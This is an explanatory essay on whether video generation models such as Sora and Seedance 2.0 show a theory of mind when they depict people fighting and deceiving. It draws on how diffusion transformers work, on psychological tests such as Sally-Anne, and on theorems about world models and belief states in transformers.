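# Does generated video of people interacting show that video models have a theory of mind?

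## Generated fights and the claim that video models understand minds

Video generation models, such as OpenAI's Sora and ByteDance's Seedance, are neural networks that produce short clips from a written description, a still image or both. Their clips now show people helping, tricking and fighting one another. Some viewers reason that a system that renders a convincing deception must in some way represent what the deceiver wants and what the victim believes. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind, the capacity to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict or explain behaviour. The viewers' inference has several steps, and each can fail separately.

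In a fight, one man feints by starting a punch and stopping short, and the other man flinches. The attacker intends his opponent to expect a blow, and the opponent protects his face because he falsely believes one is coming. A generated clip contains only the visible movements, an arm going forward and a head going back. The dispute is over whether a model could get those movements right without anything inside it that corresponds to the men's intentions and beliefs.

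### A rooftop fight from Seedance 2.0

In February 2026 the Irish director Ruairi Robinson posted a 15-second clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a crumbling rooftop at twilight. He made it with Seedance 2.0, using a two-sentence prompt according to The New York Times' *Why an A.I. Video of Tom Cruise Battling Brad Pitt Spooked Hollywood* (2026). The film site mxdwn reported that the men start at opposite ends of a balcony, trade punches and duck, and that Cruise finishes with a roundhouse kick. Neither account mentions a feint, so the feint here is an imagined addition to the real clip. But the ducking raises the same issue in a milder form, because a man who ducks in time moves before the fist arrives.

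Critics who disliked the clip still said the movement was good. *Seedance 2.0 might be gen AI video's next big hope* (Pulliam-Moore, 2026) called the output slop but credited Robinson's characters with "complex fluidity".

That fluidity may have come from real stuntmen. Kotaku reported that Aron Peterson, a software developer who has worked in film post-production, said he had found green-screen footage on Seedance's own website of two stuntmen performing the same choreography. The footage was the input to an anime-style demo. He suspected that Robinson had supplied such footage and face references along with the two lines of text. The A.V. Club's *Great job, Internet!* sided with him but could not find the footage on the site. His account fits the variations Robinson posted, which changed the dialogue, character details and camera angles but, as ARY News' *Tom Cruise, Brad Pitt* (2026) noted,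 kept the same core choreography. It also fits ByteDance's current advertising. Dreamina's *Green Screen vs Seedance 2.5* invites users of that later model to upload a green-screen video, from which the model takes movement, positioning and the interactions of several characters.

Peterson also pointed out that none of the punches land, as in a stunt fight. This is weaker evidence that the model was given a stunt video than it seems, because punches miss in most filmed fights, and a model that had learned from films might produce near misses without one. We still don't know what the input was. If the timing came from two stuntmen, the clip reflects their skill, and we can learn almost nothing from it about the model's grasp of fighting.

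### How a video diffusion model makes a clip

The general method behind such products is public. Bill Peebles, then head of the Sora team, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* that most competing models in the United States and China are diffusion transformers. *Ovi* (2025), a paper on generating video and sound together, describes the field the same way. A video diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from compressed video. It generates a clip by starting from pure noise and removing the noise.

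First, an encoder network compresses the video into a latent, a much smaller block of numbers from which a matching decoder can rebuild the picture. A five-second clip at 24 frames per second and 1280 by 720 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains about 332 million numbers. An encoder that shrinks height and width eightfold and time fourfold, and keeps 16 numbers at each remaining position, reduces this to about 7 million.

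During training, developers spoil the latents of real videos with random noise. Write z for the latent of a real clip, ε for a block of noise of the same size, and t for the noise level, which runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (nothing but noise). The spoiled latent is

zₜ = (1 − t)z + tε

The network receives zₜ, the noise level t and a text description c. In flow matching, the variant that *Ovi* reports as usual, the network's output v is an estimate of ε − z, the direction that leads from the clip to the noise. Training adjusts the network so as to shrink the average of

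‖v(zₜ, t, c) − (ε − z)‖²

Peebles described a variant in which the network predicts the noise ε. Given zₜ and a noise level below 1, either predicted quantity is enough to calculate the other.

To make a new clip, the software starts at t = 1 with random numbers. It computes v, takes a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats this, typically dozens of times. Early steps settle the coarse layout, such as where two bodies stand, and later steps add details such as fingers and fabric. The decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels.

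The denoising network is a transformer, the architecture behind language models. It cuts the latent into spacetime patches, small blocks that each cover part of the frame for a short time. Peebles explained that in the traditional design, the attention mechanism connects every patch to every other patch in the clip. With patches of two by two positions, the five-second example would contain 108,000 patches and nearly 12 billion connections.

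A language model produces one token after another, so each word depends only on earlier ones. A diffusion transformer of the kind Peebles described works on all the frames at once. In the feint, the fist and the head that recoils a second later are denoised together, and each constrains the other at every step. The procedure therefore has no moment at which the defender sees the fist and then reacts. If the model does represent what he expects, that representation must be in the activations of a network that is already processing the end of the fight along with its beginning.

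The text prompt guides the process throughout. Many systems strengthen its effect with classifier-free guidance, which computes v with and without the prompt, then exaggerates the difference. An image can also guide the process, often as a fixed first frame. Some services first have a language model expand the user's prompt, so "two men fight" may reach the video model with the fake and the flinch already written in.

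The training objective adds up squared differences between predicted and target values. A flinch at the wrong moment counts as an error only because the predicted values for those frames are wrong. Captions may expose the network to words about mental states, such as "pretends" or "tricks", but the objective never scores it on what a character believes.

The training objective contains nothing about minds, but this alone does not refute the claim, since the objective contains nothing about gravity or solid objects either. Peebles argued that a simple objective forces a model to learn richer structure once it has enough data and computing power. To predict text well, he said, "you need to develop an internal representation of how the world functions", and he thought video was closely analogous. If he is right about solid objects, the same pressure could in principle lead a model to represent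 what people are trying to do. But the model could instead learn any simpler pattern that reduces the error just as much.

### OpenAI's "internal agent"

OpenAI has come close to claiming that video models understand minds. *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the launch post for its second video model, says that earlier models would distort reality to satisfy a prompt. For example, if the prompt asked for a basketball player scoring and the shot missed, an older model might teleport the ball to the hoop, whereas in Sora 2 it rebounds off the backboard. The post adds that the model's errors often look like "mistakes of the internal agent that Sora 2 is implicitly modeling".

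In the Sequoia interview, Peebles described this as a distinction between model failure, such as a teleporting ball, and agent failure, such as a missed free throw. On his account, Sora simulates the player who misses in the course of generating the video. He wavered a little on where such agents come from. He first credited the new kind of failure to his team's research on generative modelling. When the interviewer, Sonya Huang, took this to mean that scale was not the whole story, he answered that the notion of agents was "mostly implicit from scale". He compared it with object permanence, which he said had begun to emerge in the first Sora once training passed some threshold of computation. He also thought that video, perhaps with audio, would be enough to build an accurate model of how a basketball game is played, which is a fairly bold claim because basketball is full of fakes.

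Neither the post nor Peebles's explanation describes a test of whether the model represents an agent, and a missed shot is weak evidence that it does. Footage of basketball contains plenty of misses, and a model that had learned how balls bounce and how often shots fail would produce rebounds without representing anyone's wish to score. A miss is the player's failure only if the player was trying to score, and the viewer already knows that goal from the prompt. OpenAI's wording also doesn't specify whether an "agent" is something with beliefs and intentions or only a body that moves the way players move.

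The philosopher Raphaël Millière had already assessed similar language about the first Sora, which OpenAI presented in 2024 under the heading of "world simulators". In *Are Video Generation Models World Simulators?* (2024), he judged that Sora does not simulate in the traditional sense, and that its behaviour alone cannot settle what it represents. A traditional simulator, such as the physics engine of a video game, keeps an explicit record of objects and computes each moment from the one before by fixed rules, whereas Sora denoises a whole clip jointly. By his reasoning about behaviour, neither a flawless fight nor a fist that passes through a jaw would settle whether the model represents the fighters' aims.

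If behaviour cannot settle the question, researchers have to look inside the model, which has become harder with Sora. The product has been unavailable since April 26, 2026. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company had dropped both the model and its app while cutting "side projects" that used too many servers. In October 2026 OpenAI was in talks to hand Sora to a film-technology start-up that Peebles had founded with the producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and the former Dropbox finance chief Sujay Jaswa. *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, a Chinese-language summary by 杨 (2026), said that the parties had not agreed terms and that it was unclear whether the start-up would receive the model's weights. OpenAI never released the weights publicly, so outside researchers cannot search the model for the internal agent.

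### The inference in four premises

Spelled out, the route from a generated fight to a theory of mind looks like this:

1. The clip shows people acting on intentions.
2. The model makes such clips for scenes it never saw.
3. Only a system that represents intentions could do so.
4. Representing others' intentions is theory of mind.

If all four are true, the model has a theory of mind. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say which premise fails.

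In premise 1, "shows" can only mean "depicts". A generated Brad Pitt intends nothing, so the clip can at most depict a man with intentions, as a cartoon does. The depiction is also unreliable. ByteDance itself lists consistency across multiple subjects among Seedance 2.0's weaknesses, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. *Omni-Customizer* (2026), a paper on generating video with sound, describes scenes with several interacting subjects as largely unexplored by models of that type. Still, the best clips do look like people acting on purpose, and a sceptic can grant that much for the sake of argument.

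Premise 2 is meant to rule out copying, and the dispute over the rooftop fight shows how easily it can fail. If a user supplies footage of stuntmen, the model already has the scene, including the feints. Even if the user supplies only a text prompt, "never saw" could mean that the training data didn't include this particular fight or that it didn't include any fight like it. It is very unlikely that any training video showed Cruise and Pitt in this fight. But The New York Times reported that the Motion Picture Association has accused ByteDance of using copyrighted works on a "massive scale", and if those works include action films, the model has trained on a great many staged fights. The video could then combine faces and a rooftop in a new way while using a pattern of punch and recoil that is very common in the training data.

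Premise 4 looks like a definition, but much depends on how strictly one reads "representing". An internal state that merely correlates with fights containing feints is very different from one that encodes the attacker's aim and that the model uses to determine what he does next.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. The rival explanation is that the model follows a behaviour rule, a learned link from visible cues to visible actions that involves no mental state, such as pulling the head back when a fist comes fast at the face. A good feint looks just like a punch until the fist stops, so the rule produces a correct flinch in both cases. The ordinary feint clip therefore cannot distinguish a model that follows the rule from one that represents the defender's false belief. The two models would generate different responses if the defender had watched his opponent rehearse the feint a minute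 earlier. Even then, a flinch would be an awkward measure, because people flinch by reflex at blows they know are fake. A deliberate response would be more informative, since a defender who expects the feint can step in and hit back while his opponent's arm is still out of position.

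## What counts as theory of mind, and when it is emergent

Premise 4 equates representing other people's intentions with having a theory of mind, which is correct only on some definitions. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff (1978) introduced the term in an article about a chimpanzee. They defined it so that anyone who "imputes mental states" to himself and to others has a theory of mind. They called this system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because people can use the system to predict behaviour. They set aside how good the theory has to be, so a chimpanzee that imputed only a few states, and often the wrong ones, would still qualify.

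Premack and Woodruff thought purpose or intention is the state people impute most widely. They also described a restricted theory of mind that covers what others want but not what they know. Premise 4 mentions only intentions, so even the restricted kind would satisfy it. But viewers impressed by a generated scene of deception credit the model with more, since deception depends on what the victim believes.

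### Belief, desire and intention in a feint

Psychologists usually explain an action by what the agent wants and what it believes. This desire and belief together produce an intention, which commits the agent to the action. In the feint, the attacker wants to land a body blow and believes his opponent will raise his guard if a punch starts towards the face. He therefore intends to start such a punch and then stop it.

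To predict what the defender will do, we need to know that he wants to protect his face and that he falsely believes a punch is coming. A boxer who has taken a bribe to lose may see the same fist, form the same belief and leave his face open. The psychologist Alan Leslie (2000) made this point about the field's best-known test, in which a child predicts where a girl called Sally will look for her marble. The child has to consider that Sally wants the marble as well as where she thinks it is.

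### The Sally-Anne test

Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith gave the test its standard form in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (1985), simplifying an earlier puppet play by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. An experimenter acts out a story with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. Control questions, such as where the marble really is, check that the child has followed the story. A child passes by choosing the basket, where Sally falsely believes the marble is. Four-year-olds tend to pass, and younger children tend to choose the box.

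The philosopher Daniel Dennett, commenting on Premack and Woodruff's article, was among those who saw why such a test needs a false belief. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) explains the reasoning. Suppose Anne never touches the marble. Sally's belief is then true, and a child can predict where she will look by assuming that people look for things where the things are, without considering what Sally thinks. Once Anne moves the marble, that assumption predicts that Sally will look in the box, but Sally believes the marble is still in the basket. A child who answers "the basket" must be using something other than the marble's real position.

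In a feint, as in the Sally-Anne test, a character has a false belief. A model that moved characters according to what will really happen would leave the defender standing still, because the fist is going to stop. A diffusion model could in principle do this, since it denoises the whole clip together. A generated flinch is therefore evidence against this crudest alternative to theory of mind, but the model could still be following a rule that links a fast fist to a flinch. A child could likewise pass the Sally-Anne test by expecting people to look for things where they last saw them.

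Psychologists count anyone who gives the right answer as attributing a belief to Sally, even though she is a doll and has no beliefs. So the fact that the men in a generated fight don't exist is not an objection to premise 4.

Bloom and German wanted researchers to stop treating the task as the measure of theory of mind, partly because it requires much more than reasoning about beliefs. The child has to follow two characters, remember two hiding places and understand that "where will Sally look" doesn't mean "where should she look". Three-year-olds also fail a version without any beliefs, in which an experimenter photographs a scene, rearranges it and asks what the photograph shows. Older autistic children pass the photograph version but fail the Sally-Anne test, which suggests that their difficulty is with beliefs. Younger children's failure is ambiguous because they fail both. Bloom and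 German concluded that success on the task is informative but that failure need not be, and the same applies to video. A model that shows Sally looking in the box may only have failed to retain the marble's original position.

### Five grades of the capacity

Bloom and German also argued that children who fail the false-belief task already understand a good deal about minds. Theory of mind therefore has levels, and a feint can involve at least five of them.

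Detecting agents is the least demanding of these abilities. Infants will turn to follow the "gaze" of an inanimate object if it behaves like an agent. To generate the rooftop fight, a model has to make two men move differently from the masonry crumbling around them, and any model that produces watchable fights must make some distinction between agents and objects.

Attributing goals means treating a movement as directed at an outcome. Children do this before their second birthday, and they can copy what an adult was trying to do even if the adult doesn't finish. The feint is a hard case because a punch that stops short of a face could also be a real attempt by a man who misjudged the distance. The difference in goals may become visible only afterwards, when the man who feinted throws the body blow he had planned.

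Tracking what someone has seen requires a record of which events each person could see. In an experiment that Bloom and German described, two-year-olds watched an attractive toy go onto a high shelf while a parent was either present or absent. When the children later asked for help, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards it if the parent had been absent. In the fight, the defender should flinch only if he was facing his opponent when the arm moved.

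To attribute a false belief to the defender, the model must represent both what he saw and that he mistakes the movement for the start of a real punch. That representation must also shape what he does next, such as leaving his ribs exposed.

To explain the attacker's feint, we attribute to him a belief about a belief, namely that the defender will believe the punch is real. Perner and Wimmer (1985), in *“John thinks that Mary thinks that…”*, studied such second-order beliefs in children aged five to ten. A defender can go further by guessing that his opponent expects him to fall for the feint, and only pretending to cover up. According to Premack and Woodruff, people become uncomfortable at about four levels of this nesting.

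A viewer would naturally explain a feint using the fifth grade. But the defender may need far less to flinch, because he reacts to an arm and doesn't need to consider what his opponent thinks of him.

### Tracking beliefs without representing them

Something between a behaviour rule and the full attribution of beliefs is also possible. Apperly and Butterfill (2009), in *Do humans have two systems to track beliefs and belief-like states?*, proposed that people have one system for reasoning flexibly about beliefs, which is slow and demanding, and another that is efficient but limited. They drew an analogy with number. Infants can keep exact track of about three objects but can only estimate larger collections, and adults who are prevented from counting have much the same limits. Limits like these show which system a person is using.

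Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, worked out what the efficient system might represent. They compared the problem with avoiding poisonous food. Someone can stay safe by avoiding foul smells without having any notion of toxins, and they asked whether belief has "something like an odour". Their minimal theory of mind rests on four principles:

1. Bodily movements form units directed at goals. A goal here is an outcome, so the system needn't represent anything in the agent's head.
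2. An agent can act on an object only after encountering it, which roughly means having had it in view.
3. An agent *registers* an object at the place where the agent last encountered it. To act on the object successfully, the agent must have registered it correctly.
4. An agent acts as if the object were where the agent registers it.

Sally registers the marble in the basket, so by the fourth principle she will go to the basket. This prediction is correct, even though the system represents only a relation between Sally, the marble and a place. It does not represent beliefs as attitudes to propositions, which can combine with one another in open-ended ways.

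Mistakes about identity show the difference. In Butterfill and Apperly's example, Mitch believes that Charly is in Baltimore but doesn't know that Charly and Samantha are the same person, so he may look for Samantha somewhere else. Registration is a relation to the person herself, whatever name Mitch knows her by. If he registers Charly in Baltimore, he therefore registers Samantha there too, and the minimal system can't explain why he would look for her elsewhere.

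The feint doesn't fit the minimal theory neatly. The defender's false belief is about a blow that never arrives, and Butterfill and Apperly acknowledged that nobody can register an object that never existed. But they allowed for extending the theory to properties other than location. An extended version might relate the defender to a real fist and the direction it seems to be moving, which would be enough to predict a flinch.

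A test involving identity could still distinguish this extended version from full belief attribution. Suppose the defender has watched a masked man feint all evening, then meets the same man unmasked and doesn't recognise him. A viewer would expect the defender to fall for the first feint. A model that tracked only registrations would predict that the defender is ready for it, because he has already seen this man feint.

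The minimal theory was motivated partly by reports that infants and toddlers anticipate the actions of people with false beliefs, years before they pass the Sally-Anne test. That evidence has since weakened. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) concluded that the method of one important study, which recorded where two-year-olds looked, doesn't reliably elicit predictions and so can't measure their grasp of false belief. A larger collaboration, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), tested the simpler difference between knowledge and ignorance. The anticipatory looks of 703 adults distinguished the two, but those of 521 toddlers did not do so as predicted. The minimal theory may therefore be wrong about toddlers, but it would still describe something that a system could represent, which is what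 matters for video models.

Whether Butterfill and Apperly's construction counts as "theory of mind" depends partly on which definition we choose. Some definitions require representing other people's representations, and Butterfill and Apperly accepted that their construction doesn't do this. Others require an intervening variable, meaning a single internal state that many cues affect and many predicted actions depend on, and that plays some of the roles of a mental state. Registration meets this condition once the fourth principle is added.

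### Matching judgments or matching the computation

Researchers who test language models face the same choice of definitions, and their long dispute over the models' scores owes a good deal to it. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, separated two meanings of "having" a theory of mind. A person sees an action A and infers a mental state M through some mental computation f, while a model arrives at M′ through its own computation f′:

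M = f(A)  M′ = f′(A)

One can ask whether the judgments match, M′ = M, or whether the computations match, f′ = f. Hu and colleagues added a stricter claim, that the shared computation works like a theory. On this account people have a model of how mental states cause actions and run it in reverse to get from an action back to its cause. In probabilistic form, the reversal is Bayes' rule:

P(M | A) ∝ P(A | M) P(M)

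Here P(A | M) is the probability that someone in state M would do A, and P(M) is how likely that state was beforehand.

Hu and colleagues used two imagined systems to show why matching judgments isn't enough. One multiplies by looking up answers in a table, so it gets every listed problem right without having learned how to multiply. The other is a robot whose only instruction is to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, in which an animal or child shows self-recognition by touching a mark on its own forehead. It doesn't follow that the robot recognises itself, or that the test is useless for children.

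Their scheme needs some adjustment for video, because a video model doesn't output judgments about anyone's mental state. It generates actions from a description, which is closer to P(A | M), the likelihood term in Bayes' rule. If the prompt contains "pretends to punch", the user has already supplied part of M. The closest equivalent to matching human judgments is for the characters to do what viewers would expect of people in their situation.

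Hu and colleagues argued that tests should target the computation. That is sound advice for studying how humanlike a model is, but psychologists haven't settled what the human computation, f, is. People may work out what they themselves would do in the other person's place, or may go straight from visible features to mental attributes. If they often go by visible features, a model that does the same could be more humanlike than sceptics assume. A model might also represent beliefs accurately by a method that no human uses. It would then satisfy Premack and Woodruff's definition but not the requirement that f′ = f. Premise 4 therefore mainly requires an internal state that represents what a character wants or believes, whether or not people compute it the same way.

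The table shows how much the definition changes what a video model would have to do.

| Meaning of "theory of mind" | What the video model would need | A variation on the feint that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching human expectations | Characters who act as viewers expect in many different scenes | Many fights, with viewers judging whether each man reacts sensibly |
| Theory of mind restricted to purpose | A state for each character's goal, which the model uses in generating his actions | The same arm movement as a feint and as a failed punch, with different follow-ups |
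| Minimal theory of mind | A state linking each character to what he last encountered | A defender who sees the arm move and one who is looking away |
| Full belief attribution | A state for what each character believes, including mistakes about identity | The masked man who returns unmasked |
| The human computation | The procedure that people use | No clip can settle this alone |

A model could pass the first row and fail all the others. Correct output in any of the middle three rows would make the corresponding state more plausible but would not establish it, because detailed enough behaviour rules could produce the same clips.

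### Two senses of "emergent"

People who say that theory of mind has emerged in a model may mean that it developed without anyone training the model for it, or that it appeared abruptly as models grew. Jason Wei and colleagues popularised a version of the second meaning in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Peebles combined the two senses when he described Sora's notion of agents as implicit and credited it mostly to scale.

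A model may slowly acquire an ability that nobody trained it to have, and an ability that developers deliberately train may appear suddenly. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, 2023) argues that the scoring method can also make gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose a deception clip passes only if five independent details are all correct. If the chance of getting each one right rises steadily from 50% to 90%, the pass rate jumps from 3% to 59%.

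Calling theory of mind "emergent" in video models means only that they acquire it without being trained for it. Proponents hold that models learn to represent minds as a by-product of learning to denoise footage, which could happen gradually. The psychologist Michal Kosinski used the word in this sense when he suggested that theory of mind might have spontaneously emerged in language models.

The four premises also don't establish emergence, since they would be just as sound if engineers had deliberately built a belief tracker into the model. If developers had fine-tuned a model on deception scenes and rewarded it when characters acted on their beliefs, it might have a theory of mind, but not an emergent one. If a language model wrote the flinch into the prompt, any attribution of belief may have happened before the video model started.

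### Depicting, representing and having a mind

A clip *depicts* a frightened man if viewers can see him as frightened, which even a flip book can achieve. A model *represents* his fear if it has an internal state that carries information about the fear and uses that state to produce the clip, for example to make him back away. A model could do both without feeling fear itself.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that representing a mental state is different from having one. He saw no more reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything than to expect a simulated rainstorm to leave us wet. Many philosophers reject the comparison because they think a mind consists in a certain organisation of causes and effects, so a complete enough simulation of a mind would itself be a mind. But a few activations that encode "this man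 is afraid" and alter his posture are far from a complete simulation of a frightened person, so even Searle's opponents needn't conclude that anyone is feeling fear.

If imputing a belief, to use Premack and Woodruff's verb, is itself a mental act, then only something with a mind can do it, and a theory of mind would imply that the model has beliefs of its own. Premise 4 is easier to defend in the functional sense, which requires an internal state that carries the right information and affects the output in the right way. A model could meet that standard without having conscious experience.

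This matters for moral status, meaning whether something's interests count for their own sake. Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that a being must be able to suffer and enjoy things to have interests. On his view, representing the defender's fear, even in perfect detail, would not give moral status to the model or the defender, because each would have to be able to suffer.

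## Whether predicting behaviour requires representing intentions

According to premise 3, only a system that represents intentions could generate convincing new scenes of people acting on them. The best argument for this is that intentions shape what people do next, so a model trained to predict people's movements should do better if it infers what they intend. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) quotes a version of this argument from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. He said that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". Peebles argued much the same about video. In a fight, the underlying reality includes one man's plan to fool the other.

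### Forecasting a feint

Write x for the frames so far, y for the frames to come, and I for the attacker's intention, which no frame shows directly. The best possible forecast is then

p(y | x) = Σ_I p(y | x, I) p(I | x)

Here p(I | x) is the probability of each intention given the frames so far, and p(y | x, I) is the probability of a continuation if the attacker has that intention. A model that forecast this way would estimate what the attacker intends and then predict what someone with that intention would do. It would have at least the restricted theory of mind that covers purposes.

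Suppose that 20% of attacks are feints, and that the attacker's weight stays on his back foot in 90% of feints but only 30% of real punches. A feint with the weight back then has a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and a real punch with the weight back has a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Seeing the weight stay back therefore raises the chance of a feint from 20% to

p(feint | weight back) = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%

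If the weight moves forward, the chance of a feint drops to 0.02 / 0.58, or about 3%. For simplicity, suppose also that the fist always stops short in a feint and never does in a real punch. Then if the weight stays back, the forecast is a 43% chance that the fist will stop.

Now imagine a model with no variable for intention. It has only a table of what happened in 1,000 earlier attacks.

| Attacker's weight | Attacks | Fist stopped short | Share |
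|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed back | 420 | 180 | 43% |
| Moved forward | 580 | 20 | 3% |

The table gives the same forecast, and would do so whatever numbers we had chosen. Intention appears on the right-hand side of the equation, but the sum removes it, so the left-hand side relates only visible frames. The equation would also hold if I stood for any other variable, even one unrelated to behaviour. It describes one way to calculate the best forecast, and any other method that arrives at the same p(y | x) is equally accurate.

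The two methods can give different answers when circumstances change. If the attacker feints half the time, a model with a variable for intention could replace the 20% with 50%, which would raise the chance of a feint after the weight stays back to 0.45 / 0.60, or 75%. The table would still give 43%. But a larger table, with a column for how often each man has feinted before, could also learn the 75% from enough examples. A single internal state for the intention might take less space than a huge table, but the prediction doesn't require one.

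### What the theorems prove

Several mathematical results seem to turn the prediction argument into a proof. The oldest is the good regulator theorem, which the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, proved about anything that acts to keep outcomes steady. In their setting, an event s in the system and the regulator's response r together produce an outcome z. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how spread out they are, as small as possible:

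H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same event, so a mapping from events to responses fully describes its behaviour. If a regulator's responses to one event led to different outcomes, it could reduce the entropy of the outcomes by using one of those responses more often and another less often. An optimal regulator therefore gets only one outcome from each event, and the simplest one uses a single response to get it.

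"Model" in the paper's title refers to this mapping. Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, and described those as unnecessarily complex. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *General agents contain world models* that the mapping can be constant. A boxer who keeps both gloves in front of his face whatever his opponent does may get the same result against punches and feints, and would count as a model of his opponent under the theorem.

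Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, tried to repair the theorem. They proved that an observer can interpret any agent that regulates successfully as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from sensory input. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they belong to the observer's interpretation as much as to the agent. Premise 3 requires something stronger, an internal state that the model uses. In any case, a video generator isn't a regulator in the ordinary sense, since it doesn't act on a scene to keep the outcome steady.

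Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result of their own, about agents that pursue goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent sees the state fully and chooses actions. It must be able to achieve goals made up of as many as n successive subgoals, with a success rate that falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ. Anyone who can query such an agent can then recover each transition probability P with an error of no more than

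√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 20%, n is 101 and δ is 10%, the error is at most 6 percentage points. The method offers the agent a choice between two goals, such as making a transition happen at most k times in a series of tries or more than k times. The agent's first action reveals which goal it is pursuing, and the value of k at which it switches reveals how likely the transition is. A further proof shows that an agent that considers only the immediate results of its actions needs no such model.

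This theorem covers only environments that the agent can see in full, but intentions are hidden. Richens and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to partly hidden environments, on the condition that the agent's goals refer to the hidden states themselves. An agent whose goals refer only to what it observes can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

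A video generator has no actions or goals to choose between, so it is not an agent of this kind. Even if we treat its training objective as a goal, that goal refers only to the contents of the clip, which are observations, so the nearest equivalent in Cifuentes's framework is the case in which the theorem fails. A similar theorem might apply if developers scored a model on whether characters' movements fitted their real intentions, but the denoising objective does not measure this.

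### Belief states in transformers

The work by Shai and colleagues is closer to video generation, because it concerns transformers that learn to predict. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, processes that move between hidden states and emit a visible token at each step. An ideal observer of such a process keeps a *belief state*, a list of probabilities for the hidden states. Write η for that list and T⁽ˣ⁾ for the matrix that gives the probability of each move that emits token x. After seeing x, the observer updates to

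η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the calculation from the feint. The starting belief is (0.2, 0.8) for feint and punch. Seeing the weight stay back multiplies these by 0.9 and 0.3, which gives (0.18, 0.24), and dividing by 0.42 gives (0.43, 0.57).

Shai and colleagues used linear regression to look for these belief states in the transformer's activations. For one process with three hidden states, the theory predicted that the belief states would form a fractal pattern in a triangle. The regression recovered this pattern from the 64-dimensional activations, even when they fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. The pattern vanished when they shuffled which belief state went with which input.

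A second process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same prediction for the next token. Distances between belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's activations, while distances between next-token predictions accounted for 31%. A network that stored only next-token predictions would represent many of those belief states alike, so this one had apparently kept information that would matter only later in the sequence.

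This is good evidence that training on prediction can lead a network to represent hidden states that nobody labelled. A defender of premise 3 could reasonably expect something similar for intentions, which often affect what a person does several seconds later. But the experiments used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three kinds of token. They also didn't test whether the networks perform the Bayesian updates or only store something that matches the results.

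According to the theory behind the experiments, a predictor needs only to distinguish pasts that lead to different futures. It needn't represent the particular hidden states that produced the data, because infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, and the sequences don't determine which one did. In the feint, the predictor needs only one number, 0.43. We could call it the probability that the attacker intends to deceive or the probability that the fist will stop, and the theory gives no reason to prefer the mental description. The mental description would become more plausible if the same internal state also predicted the body blow that follows and where the attacker looks beforehand.

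### From an ideal predictor to a video generator

Even if an ideal predictor had to represent intentions, a real video model might not, because its training reduces an error averaged over the whole video, and intentions affect only a little of it. Suppose the fist, the arm and the threatened head cover 3% of the frame for one second of a five-second clip. They make up 0.6% of what the network has to predict. Predicting the feint better reduces the error only in that 0.6%, while rendering crumbling masonry better may reduce it across much more of the video.

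This objection should weaken as models improve. Shai and colleagues found that belief states became easier to recover as their networks' predictions got closer to the optimum. The bound from Richens and colleagues likewise allows for imperfect agents and tightens as they become more capable. Still, a model may have to be very good before accounting for a fighter's plans noticeably reduces its error.

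An ideal predictor can also ignore anything that never affects a visible frame. One fighter may feint to expose his opponent's ribs, and another to find out how fast his opponent reacts. If both move in the same way until the clip ends, distinguishing their intentions doesn't improve the model's predictions. This is more likely with short training clips, because a plan that becomes visible only a minute later has no effect on the prediction error. The prediction argument can therefore show at most that models represent intentions that make a visible difference within a clip.

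The largest difference between theory and practice is that a diffusion model doesn't usually forecast the future from the past. With squared error, the ideal output of the denoising network is the average of ε − z over all the clips that fit the noisy latent zₜ and the prompt c. We can split this average by intention too:

v(zₜ, t, c) = Σ_I p(I | zₜ, c) · E[ε − z | zₜ, c, I]

where E stands for the average. Intention is back in the equation, but the evidence for it is now a noisy version of the whole clip. When generation starts, the latent is pure noise, so only the prompt affects the chance of a feint. As the noise clears, the latent begins to show where the fist will end up. The model then doesn't need the attacker's weight to forecast whether the fist will stop, because the fist's path is already taking shape. It needs to make the feet and the fist agree, and for that it can use the same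 correlations as the table.

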